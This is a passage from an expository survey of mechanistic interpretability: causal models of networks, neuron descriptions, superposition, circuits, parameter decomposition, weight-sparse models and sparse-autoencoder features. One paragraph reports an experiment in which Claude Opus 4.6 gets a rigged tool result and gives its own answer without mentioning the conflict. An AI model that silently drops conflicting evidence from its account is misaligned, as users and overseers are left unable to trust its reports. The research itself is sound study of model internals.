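In the exclusive-or network, for example, one could rename $h_1$ "brightness" and $h_2$ "size". On input (1,1) the network returns 0, and if "size" had been 0 it would have returned 2. This is a counterfactual answer, the highest level of Pearl's hierarchy, even though $h_2$ does not represent size. Tull and colleagues make the general point that this hierarchy, which ranks questions by how much causal knowledge they require, is independent of whether a model has an interpretation.

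Some names still fit better than others. "Both inputs are on" suits $h_2$, which is 1 only on input (1,1), whereas "size" has no connection with anything the network receives or returns. But judging whether a name fits requires a standard that the SCM does not include. Some philosophers hold that a variable's causal role gives it meaning, but that is an additional claim about meaning that is not part of the SCM either.

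A study by Bau and colleagues, which Moraffah and colleagues describe, separates naming units from testing their causal effects. To learn how certain networks generate images, the researchers used a dictionary of object classes to name units whose activity matched the location of objects in a given class. They then intervened on sets of units to estimate their effect on whether the object appeared.

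### What an uninterpreted causal model provides

A causal model of a network is useful even when nobody knows what its variables mean. Anyone can follow an input through every mechanism to the output and, if the output is wrong, inspect the calculation that produced it.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine the output, so the causal model also predicts the effects of edits exactly. Making these predictions generally requires running the edited network, which takes as much work as doing the experiment, but a few follow from the graph alone. For example, in a language model whose attention heads only move information from earlier tokens to later ones, changing an activation at the seventh token cannot affect anything computed at the first six.

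Researchers can find out where a behaviour comes from before they know what the responsible parts represent. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers how much an attention head contributes to correct factual recall. Answering this requires a description of the behaviour, but the head can be identified by number alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a common strategy called "where-then-what", which first finds a circuit (a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour) and then interprets it. In the paper's experiments, one circuit could have several interpretations, so finding a circuit does not settle what its parts mean. The paper also mentions a pragmatic view that explanations need only support prediction or control, which may be enough for someone who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour.

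Whether causal structure makes a model interpretable depends on the definition of interpretability. Moraffah and colleagues collect several definitions, including one by which a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can consistently predict its decisions. Tull and colleagues discuss Zachary Lipton's analysis, which distinguishes being able to grasp the whole model at once ("simulatability") from having an intuitive explanation of each part ("decomposability"). Lipton's third sense, algorithmic transparency, covers matters such as guarantees about how training behaves, which a causal model of the finished network doesn't address.

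| Sense of "interpretable" | Does an uninterpreted causal model of a large network meet it? |
|---|---|
| Questions about interventions and counterfactuals have answers | Yes |
| The function from input to output is known | Yes |
| Causal mechanisms between input and output are known | Yes, though only as arithmetic |
| A person can consistently predict the decisions | Only by running the model |
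| A person can take in the whole model at once | No |
| Every part has an intuitive explanation | No |

Tull and colleagues distinguish the two halves of this table by calling a model a black box if people don't know what function it computes, and opaque if they know the function but can't make sense of it. Access to the complete SCM solves the first problem but not the second.

Faithfulness to the network is also not enough to make a model interpretable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's faithfulness by how closely its intermediate values match the network's activations, and the network's own SCM matches them perfectly. Yet they say that understanding remains elusive even with exact knowledge of the weights and unlimited power to intervene. In their view, a good explanation must also compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it, which a zip file generally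 does not. They expect the relevant variables to be mostly unseen entities that researchers must posit and discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles, rather than neurons or weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that such variables exist in a form people can understand, but this remains an open question, and they say the whole field depends on it.

### A full interpretation still describes the model

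Tull and colleagues say that even if researchers named every variable in a network correctly, the causal structure would usually still be that of the model alone. They show how readers go wrong using the example of the stroke predictor, which has a misleading coefficient for body mass index. Adding an interpreted hidden variable to that example does not remove the problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a part of the network computes a variable $K$ from body mass index $B$, and that researchers have established that $K$ is the network's estimate of frailty. For one person, with age, profession and exercise habits held fixed, the equations are

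$$K = 30 - B, \quad \text{predicted risk} = 13 + 0.4K$$

with the risk in per cent. At a body mass index of 25, $K$ is 5 and the predicted risk is 15%. Under $do(B = 30)$, $K$ falls to 0 and the prediction to 13%. Every variable has a meaning and the calculation is exact, but it would still be a mistake to tell this person to gain weight.

The data might show this pattern because some illnesses make people both thinner and more likely to have a stroke. In that case, frailty causes low weight in the patients, whereas the arrow in the network runs from weight to estimated frailty. Estimating a cause from its effects is a normal way to make predictions, so the network isn't wrong, but gaining weight would change the estimate without curing the illness.

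Findings about a model can still guide research on the world. Carloni and colleagues discuss Zednik and Boelsen's work on a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. If lowering a patient's weight in the input lowers the predicted risk, scientists have a reason to test whether losing weight prevents the disease, but they still have to run the test.

### Compositionally interpretable models

Tull and colleagues propose a category they call compositionally interpretable models, in which every variable and every mechanism has at least an abstract interpretation. They consider the category most useful when the variables' values also have meanings and when the model's structure corresponds to structure in the thing modelled.

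Simple rule-based models are familiar examples of interpretable models. Tull and colleagues take one from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it performs as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system for the same task. For a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, the first rule doesn't apply but the second does, so the model predicts an arrest. These steps explain the prediction because each one refers to something people understand.

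Tull and colleagues generalise such reasoning to "rewrite explanations", in which a series of equations leads from the input to the output and every part of every equation has an interpretation. They point out that without the last requirement, writing down what each neuron does to an input would count as explaining the output. They call the idea speculative and say its practical use has yet to be demonstrated.

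Interpreted hidden variables also make interventions more informative. Suppose changing one input changes a model's decision, and setting a named intermediate variable to the value it takes after that change produces the new decision regardless of the other intermediate variable's value. We can then identify both the input and the intermediate quantity that made the difference.

Causal models as epidemiologists use them generally count as interpretable. The smoking model does when its mechanisms are conditional probabilities, because every variable in it has at least an abstract interpretation. On a strict reading of the definition, the same model written as an SCM would not count unless someone also specified what the noise terms represent. As Tull and colleagues point out, the causal model of a neural network is not automatically interpretable, but it would be if someone supplied the missing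 interpretations for its variables.

Carloni and colleagues regard causal models with hundreds of variables as a weak point of their own position, because the graph would contain too much information to read. Tull and colleagues think size affects a model's simplicity but not its interpretability. They say a huge model remains interpretable if all its parts have meanings, since people can use software to trace its decisions. This stretches the ordinary sense of "interpretable", because nobody could take in a billion named variables, but the names at least give the software terms for reporting what it finds.

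Tull and colleagues think that naming all the parts of an ordinary trained network would arguably solve the main problems of explainable AI, but is unlikely to succeed. There is no particular reason for a network to use human concepts, and some training methods encourage it to spread information over many neurons. Dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, is one example. Tull and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One is to ensure that a network behaves approximately like an interpreted model, for instance through causal abstraction. The other, for high-stakes decisions, is to build an interpreted model for the particular case from expert knowledge and causal discovery, and to accept the drawbacks.

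## Neurons and weights as causal variables

Neurons and weights are the natural candidates to try to name first, because every network already has them. Other candidates, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, come from a second model that someone has to train.

### How a neuron gets a description

Researchers usually guess what a neuron represents by running the network on a large collection of text and looking for what the passages that activate the neuron most have in common. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to automate this, producing descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five containing the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

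*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. The tests used new sentences, some with words the description covered and others with words the neuron responded to. Overall, the neurons were active on 64% of the words their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the words that made the neurons active. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

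Ten passages are too few to reveal such errors. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake can be detected only if "2001" happens to appear in one of the five random passages.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the descriptions implied. For example, a model that correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" must carry the year from the prompt to the answer. If one neuron carries it, replacing that neuron's activation with its activation on a prompt about another year should change the answer to match the other prompt. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions.

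This was an early method applied to a weak model, and the second test is demanding, since a neuron that carries a concept jointly with twenty others would fail it. The first test is lenient in that it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero. Even a perfect result would therefore not show how an activation of 0.5 differs in meaning from one of 3. In Tull and colleagues' terms, the neuron would have an abstract interpretation but no concrete one.

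### Several meanings in one neuron

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses language models to describe neurons without assuming that each has a single meaning. The method lists every pattern that might explain a neuron's strongest activations, breaks the list into separate conditions and groups the similar ones. It then repeatedly revises each group's description, checking how well the description predicts the neuron's activations on other text.

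The method found an average of about five meanings, or groups of conditions, per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts are rough because they depend on how finely the method groups conditions. The revised descriptions had average correlations with the real activations of between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer, so much of what these neurons do remains undescribed.

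The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network that has to record more features than it has neurons can store each feature as a pattern across several neurons. Suppose two neurons must record whether a text is in French ($F$), is a poem ($P$) or is computer code ($C$), with each feature equal to 0 or 1:

$$n_1 = F + C, \quad n_2 = P + C$$

The next layer can recover the three features with three detectors:

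$$\hat F = \mathrm{relu}(n_1 - n_2), \quad \hat P = \mathrm{relu}(n_2 - n_1), \quad \hat C = \mathrm{relu}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

| Text | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $\hat F$ | $\hat P$ | $\hat C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| English poem | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Computer code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French poem | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are right, but the network misclassifies a French poem as computer code. This error matters little if French poems are rare in the training data, and the network has stored three features in two neurons. Superposition works best when the features rarely occur together.

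Neither neuron has a single meaning here. $n_1$ could be read as "French or code", which is accurate unless the two occur together, but none of the three detectors uses that category. Intervening on $n_1$ doesn't identify a single meaning either, because the effect depends on the text. When the text is code, $do(n_1 = 0)$ leaves the activations at (0,1), so the network classifies the code as a poem. When the text is French prose, the same intervention leaves them at (0,0), and the network detects nothing.

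### Small circuits of neurons

Many researchers stopped using neurons as their units because neurons can be polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that this was premature in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They looked for the smallest part of Llama 3.1 8B that could make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the model's units by their estimated effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb. They then kept the top units, fixed the rest at their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

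About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Fixing those neurons at their average activations and leaving the rest alone removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features that performed equally well were no smaller.

Part of the improvement came from using the neurons' activations directly. An MLP multiplies these activations by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream, and earlier comparisons had used the values after this multiplication. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which encourages features to line up with single neurons, while no such function is applied to the matrix's outputs. A more accurate way of estimating effects closed the remaining gap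 between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

They also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, their method found 257 neurons with large estimated effects. They picked 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in the way the groups' names suggested. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

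This is much better evidence than there was for the 2023 descriptions, because the interventions had the effects one would expect from the names. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, and the other 234 remain largely unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

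The result is compatible with the finding that neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have about five meanings each, because a circuit covers one task and a polysemantic neuron may have only one of its meanings on that task. In the example above, if every test text were French prose or an English poem, $n_1$ would detect French, and every intervention would support the name "French detector". The name would fail if the tests also included computer code. Similarly, a name that works for questions about state capitals may not hold for other inputs.

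### What an intervention can miss

A component can also matter to a behaviour even if removing it changes little. McGrath and colleagues found this in their 7-billion-parameter model using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. They also measured its total effect, which is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt, averaged over 15 such prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer may also disrupt the layers after it.

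For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 in two example prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more and partly made up the loss. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the word's score also lowered it less. They call the compensation by later attention layers the Hydra effect. Dropout does not explain it, because they trained this model without dropout.

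A two-variable network shows the extreme case:

$$b = \mathrm{relu}(1 - a), \quad y = a + b$$

If $a$ is 1, then $b$ is 0, and $a$ supplies the whole output of 1. Under $do(a = 0)$, $b$ rises to 1 and $y$ doesn't change, so the total effect of $a$ on $y$ is zero. The contribution of $a$ shows up only if we hold $b$ at 0 while setting $a$ to 0, which lowers $y$ to 0.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a related problem, overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Suppose $y = \max(a, b)$ and both $a$ and $b$ are 1. Removing either one leaves $y$ at 1, so each appears to have no effect, but removing both brings $y$ to 0. Unlike the backup in the Hydra effect, $b$ is already active and doesn't respond to the removal of $a$. Testing components in pairs would reveal the problem here, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs,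 and pairwise tests would still miss three causes that are each sufficient.

It is also risky to combine several measured effects into a chain. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Dependence of this kind isn't transitive. The same thing happens in a network with

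$$b_1 = a, \quad b_2 = a, \quad y = b_1 - b_2.$$

Here $b_1$ depends on $a$, and $y$ depends on $b_1$, but changing $a$ never changes $y$ because the two paths cancel. Mueller expects dependence to be non-transitive in most networks because neurons influence each other along many paths. The exception is when all the influence passes through one intermediate variable, such as the whole residual stream after a layer, but that variable is too large to interpret.

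This affects which components researchers include in a circuit. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Their circuit included a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but none of the components that affect that feature, because their method kept only components with a measurable effect on the final answer. Mueller reran the method to find what affects the feature, and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number lists, to detectors of increasing sequences. These components explain how the model recognises a sequence. But searching for everything that affects a feature also finds many irrelevant components, such as one that responds to numbers in citations, and the full graph would soon be too large to read.

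### Why a single weight seldom has a meaning

A weight acts together with the other weights that feed the same unit. The French detector, $\mathrm{relu}(n_1 - n_2)$, has a weight of +1 from $n_1$ and −1 from $n_2$. When the text is computer code, the first weight wrongly contributes +1 towards "French" and the second cancels it, so the first weight helps to detect French only because the second is there.

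A weight's value also depends on the coordinates of the activations it multiplies. Suppose one layer adds two numbers, $r_1$ and $r_2$, to the residual stream, and a neuron in a later layer takes $r_1 + r_2$ as input, so its weights are 1 and 1. If we rewrite both layers in terms of $s_1 = r_1 + r_2$ and $s_2 = r_1 - r_2$, the neuron's weights become 1 and 0, but the network computes the same outputs. The numbers in the residual stream don't pass through individual nonlinear functions as neurons do, so there is usually little reason to prefer one set of coordinates to the other.

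Even a weight that connects two units with clear meanings may have no useful role. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between more readable units: tokens, positions, learned features and possible outputs. This produces about 331 million connections, all of which pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths in the network lower that score, so the connection has only a small effect, which makes predictions worse.

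Such interference weights are a by-product of storing many connections in few numbers. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's predictions raised its loss (a measure of prediction error) by only 0.01. But the remaining network is still complex, with more helpful connections than the original model has parameters.

### Splitting weights into working parts

Parameter decomposition looks for meaningful units that are made of many weights. It splits a network's weight matrices into pieces that add up to the original. The weights of the three detectors, with rows for French, poem and code and columns for $n_1$ and $n_2$, can serve as an example:

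$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both pieces are rank-one matrices, so each computes one linear combination of the neurons and passes it on in fixed proportions. The first computes $n_1 - n_2$ and separates French from poetry, while the second computes $n_1 + n_2$ and detects code. For French prose or an English poem, the network needs only the first piece, because removing the second leaves the code detector at 0. For code it needs only the second, because $n_1 - n_2 = 1 - 1 = 0$.

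We could also split the matrix into its two columns, but the network would then need both pieces to recognise code. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't show which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses on its actual inputs. Parameter decomposition therefore favours splits in which each input needs few pieces.

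The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), makes each piece as large as the whole network, which takes a great deal of memory. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it, training makes the pieces add up to the original weights while only those with the highest estimated effect are active on each example. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses rank-one pieces to reduce the memory needed. A second network learns to predict which pieces are needed for each input, and the method checks these predictions by weakening the supposedly unnecessary pieces at random.

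*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It added an adversary that searches for the combination of pieces treated as unnecessary whose removal does the most damage. This test is stricter than removing all of those pieces at once. If two pieces have opposite effects, removing both may change nothing, but the adversary can remove one and expose the effect of the other. The method also can't treat two pieces as unnecessary when either one is sufficient (overdetermination), because removing both would change the output.

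The decomposition used 9,972 pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. Many respond to recognisable things. One is active on the word "it", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Bushnaq and colleagues also found a pair of pieces that directs attention to recent tokens through several attention heads at once, so the meaningful unit in this case was not a single weight or head. Removing one of the two greatly reduced this attention, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect.

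The number of pieces in use doesn't seem to depend on how many the researchers allow. When they varied the allowed number eightfold, the number in use (counted slightly differently) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In contrast, transcoders, which are learned features that imitate MLPs, kept splitting into more features as the researchers allowed more.

But the pieces that the method marks as necessary don't fully reproduce the model. Keeping only these pieces raises the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The pieces also withstand only a weak adversary. The divergence between the predictions of the altered and original models was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, but 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance isn't necessarily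 desirable, though they don't claim to have reached the right level of resistance.

Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the number they read was positive and one when it was negative. In the example above, a positive $n_1 - n_2$ in the first piece indicates French and a negative one indicates a poem. The method penalises pieces that many inputs need, which favours separating such jobs, but it did not always separate them.

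Later work tries to make the method more efficient or better grounded. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computation. *Weights Read and Write Features* decomposes activations and weights together, so that each piece of a matrix reads and writes identified features. The paper applies this approach to a well-known circuit that language models use to identify who receives something in a sentence.

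### Networks with mostly zero weights

A different approach is to train the network so that its individual weights are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

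For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, they searched for the smallest circuit in the model that still performed well when all other activations were fixed at their averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall prediction error.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. In the first layer, one variable is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double quotation mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first variable to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Each sign of the second variable has a stated meaning, so the variable comes close to having a concrete interpretation within this task. Gao and colleagues found that only some of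 the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The interpretation correctly predicted an error on inputs not used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence for it.

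The method is impractical for large models because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists scaling the method as an open problem as of November 2026. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

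The small circuits may also misrepresent the models they come from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and also found smaller circuits in most cases. But the search could find a circuit even for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

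Some nodes also changed their meaning when the search removed the rest of the network. One was negative on women's names in the circuit but positive on men's names in the full model. In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, apparently because they chose whichever pronoun didn't fit the second person.

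Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but not necessarily the sparse training. The bracket circuit seems less affected by this criticism because it predicted errors in the complete model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. This also avoids a problem with parameter decomposition, whose pieces might reflect the training of the decomposition more than the network itself. They set a weight to zero, find the positions in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write short programs that identify such positions. Then they restore the weight only at the positions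 a program identifies. A program passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the program identifies no more than half of all positions.

The percentages below are for nonzero weights in the MLPs whose descriptions held up reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
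| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

In Gao and colleagues' model, one weight matters only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, each with its own description, and several of the descriptions concern how many digits the number has. The percentages would probably be higher if the programs could recognise more than nearby tokens. But as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, the descriptions specify when a weight matters, not what it computes. If we know only that a weight matters at "import", we can't tell whether it helps the model predict a library's name, rules out another continuation, or corrects another weight's output.

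## Learned features as causal variables

Superposition can spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers often train a second model to re-express the network's activations as learned features, which may be easier to name. The second model is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each feature can serve as a variable in a causal model. But unlike neurons, features might not accurately represent the network, and training the second model again might produce different ones.

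### From activations to features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

$$f = \mathrm{relu}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training sets the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$. Column $d_i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of feature $i$, meaning the pattern of activations that the feature adds when it is active. A common version of the loss, averaged over many texts, is

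$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The first term measures how far the reconstructed activations are from the original ones. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the size of each feature's contribution, so most features stay at 0 on any given text. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

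The network that stored French, poetry and computer code in two neurons shows what the penalty does. Suppose an SAE has three features with directions (1,0) for French, (0,1) for poetry and (1,1) for code. Computer code produces the activations (1,1), which the decoder can rebuild exactly from the code feature alone or from the French and poetry features together. The penalty is about $1.41\lambda$ for the code feature, because the length of (1,1) is about 1.41, and $2\lambda$ for the other two together. The penalty therefore favours the description that uses only one feature.

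To set feature $i$ to a value $c$, researchers usually add $(c - f_i)\,d_i$ to the network's own activations and let the network continue from there. When the input is computer code, setting the code feature to 0 changes the activations from (1,1) to (0,0), and the network then detects nothing, as the feature's name suggests. Setting the neuron $n_1$ to 0 had instead made the network classify the code as a poem, so the neuron doesn't behave as its name suggests in this case.

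But an SAE isn't a bijective translation of the kind Geiger and colleagues describe, because it has more features than activations. If someone sets the French and poetry features to 1 and the code feature to 0, the decoder turns this into the activations (1,1), which the encoder turns back into the code feature alone. As with total cholesterol and its two parts, not every combination of feature values is possible.

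The loss also depends only on the activations, not on how later layers use them. In this small example, the features match the detectors in the network's next layer, but the training does not guarantee this.

### Replacement models and their error terms

An SAE describes activations at one place in a network. To describe an MLP's computation, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse features. These features take the place of the MLP's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders produces a new causal model, called a replacement model, whose variables are features.

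The transcoders' predictions are never perfect, so researchers add error terms. If an MLP's real output on some prompt is $m$, then

$$m = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_d + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features and the constant miss. For a single prompt, one can then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. With the attention patterns held fixed, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to the input of a later feature $j$ is $f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $e_j$ is the row of encoder weights for feature $j$.

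In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to investigate a mistake by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model. They gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. These features influenced its answer more than a feature for the tool's "92" did. This suggests that the model had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on its own result.

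With error terms, a replacement model always gives the right output on the prompt it was built for, however poor its features are. For example, suppose we replace the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network, $y = \mathrm{relu}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(a+b-1)$, with a single feature $g = \mathrm{relu}(a+b)$ and predict $y = g$. On input (1,1), $g$ is 2 and the correct output is 0, so an error term of −2 makes the total right. If we then set $b$ to 0 and keep the error term at −2, $g$ falls to 1 and the replacement model returns −1, while the real network returns 1.

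A replacement model can also have no errors and still compute its answers differently. Take the features

$$g_1 = \mathrm{relu}(a-b), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{relu}(b-a), \quad y = g_1 + g_2.$$

These features give the correct output on all four inputs, and each has an obvious meaning, namely that one input is on and the other is off. A sparsity penalty would favor them over the original neurons because at most one is active at a time. But the original network counts the inputs and subtracts, so an intervention that sets $a$ and $b$ to ½ makes it return 1, while the replacement model returns 0. An attribution graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the original network, which researchers can test by changing the same features there.

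SAE features can miss a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Using SAEs at several layers could make this worse. The estimate relied on extrapolation and concerned the SAEs of 2024, but it explains why error terms matter. Error terms restore the model's original output by assigning everything the features miss to variables that have no meaning.

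In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata objects to studying a second model in place of the network. He argues that neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, were confusing because of the model's architecture and weak research tools, not superposition. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He also thinks that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This seems to conflict with the average of five meanings per neuron that Liu and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, though Cammarata regards some apparently unrelated meanings as cases of one more general pattern.

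### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty can give a feature a misleading meaning even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose one number in a network is 1 if a text mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if it mentions a dog and 0 otherwise. A text about a cat produces (1,0) and a text about a dog produces (1,1). An SAE could have an "animal" feature with direction (1,0) and a "dog" feature with direction (0,1). Both would be active on texts about dogs, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. If the dog feature has direction (1,1) instead, it can reconstruct the activations alone with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, and the animal feature can stay at 0 on these texts.

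Training therefore favours an "animal" feature that does not activate on texts about dogs. This is called feature absorption, because the more specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. If a fifth of the texts about animals are about dogs, the animal feature misses that fifth. Every text that activates it still mentions an animal, so its strongest examples do not reveal the gap. Interventions are misleading too. Setting the animal feature to 0 on a text about a dog changes nothing, because it is already 0. A researcher might conclude that the network does not use the fact that dogs are animals, although the first number encodes it.

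The variables in the causal model also depend on how many features the researcher allows. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Leask and colleagues (2025) for the finding that a concept with a single feature in a small SAE may have several more specific ones in a larger SAE, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small SAE might have one feature for animals, which gives the causal model an "animal" variable, while a larger one might have separate features for dogs, cats and horses. The weight pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition seemed to avoid this problem.

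Setting "animal" to 0 in the larger SAE would require changing all the animal features together. This suggests treating a group of features as one variable, even if no single feature in it has a stable meaning.

### When a group of features keeps its meaning

Zaghw and colleagues work out when this is safe. They divide the features into blocks and match each block with one concept in a simpler causal model. A function computes the concept's value from the values of all the features in its block. Setting the whole block must have the same result, at the level of concepts, as setting the concept. A simpler model that meets these conditions is a constructive causal abstraction, a type of causal abstraction in which each concept has its own separate group of variables.

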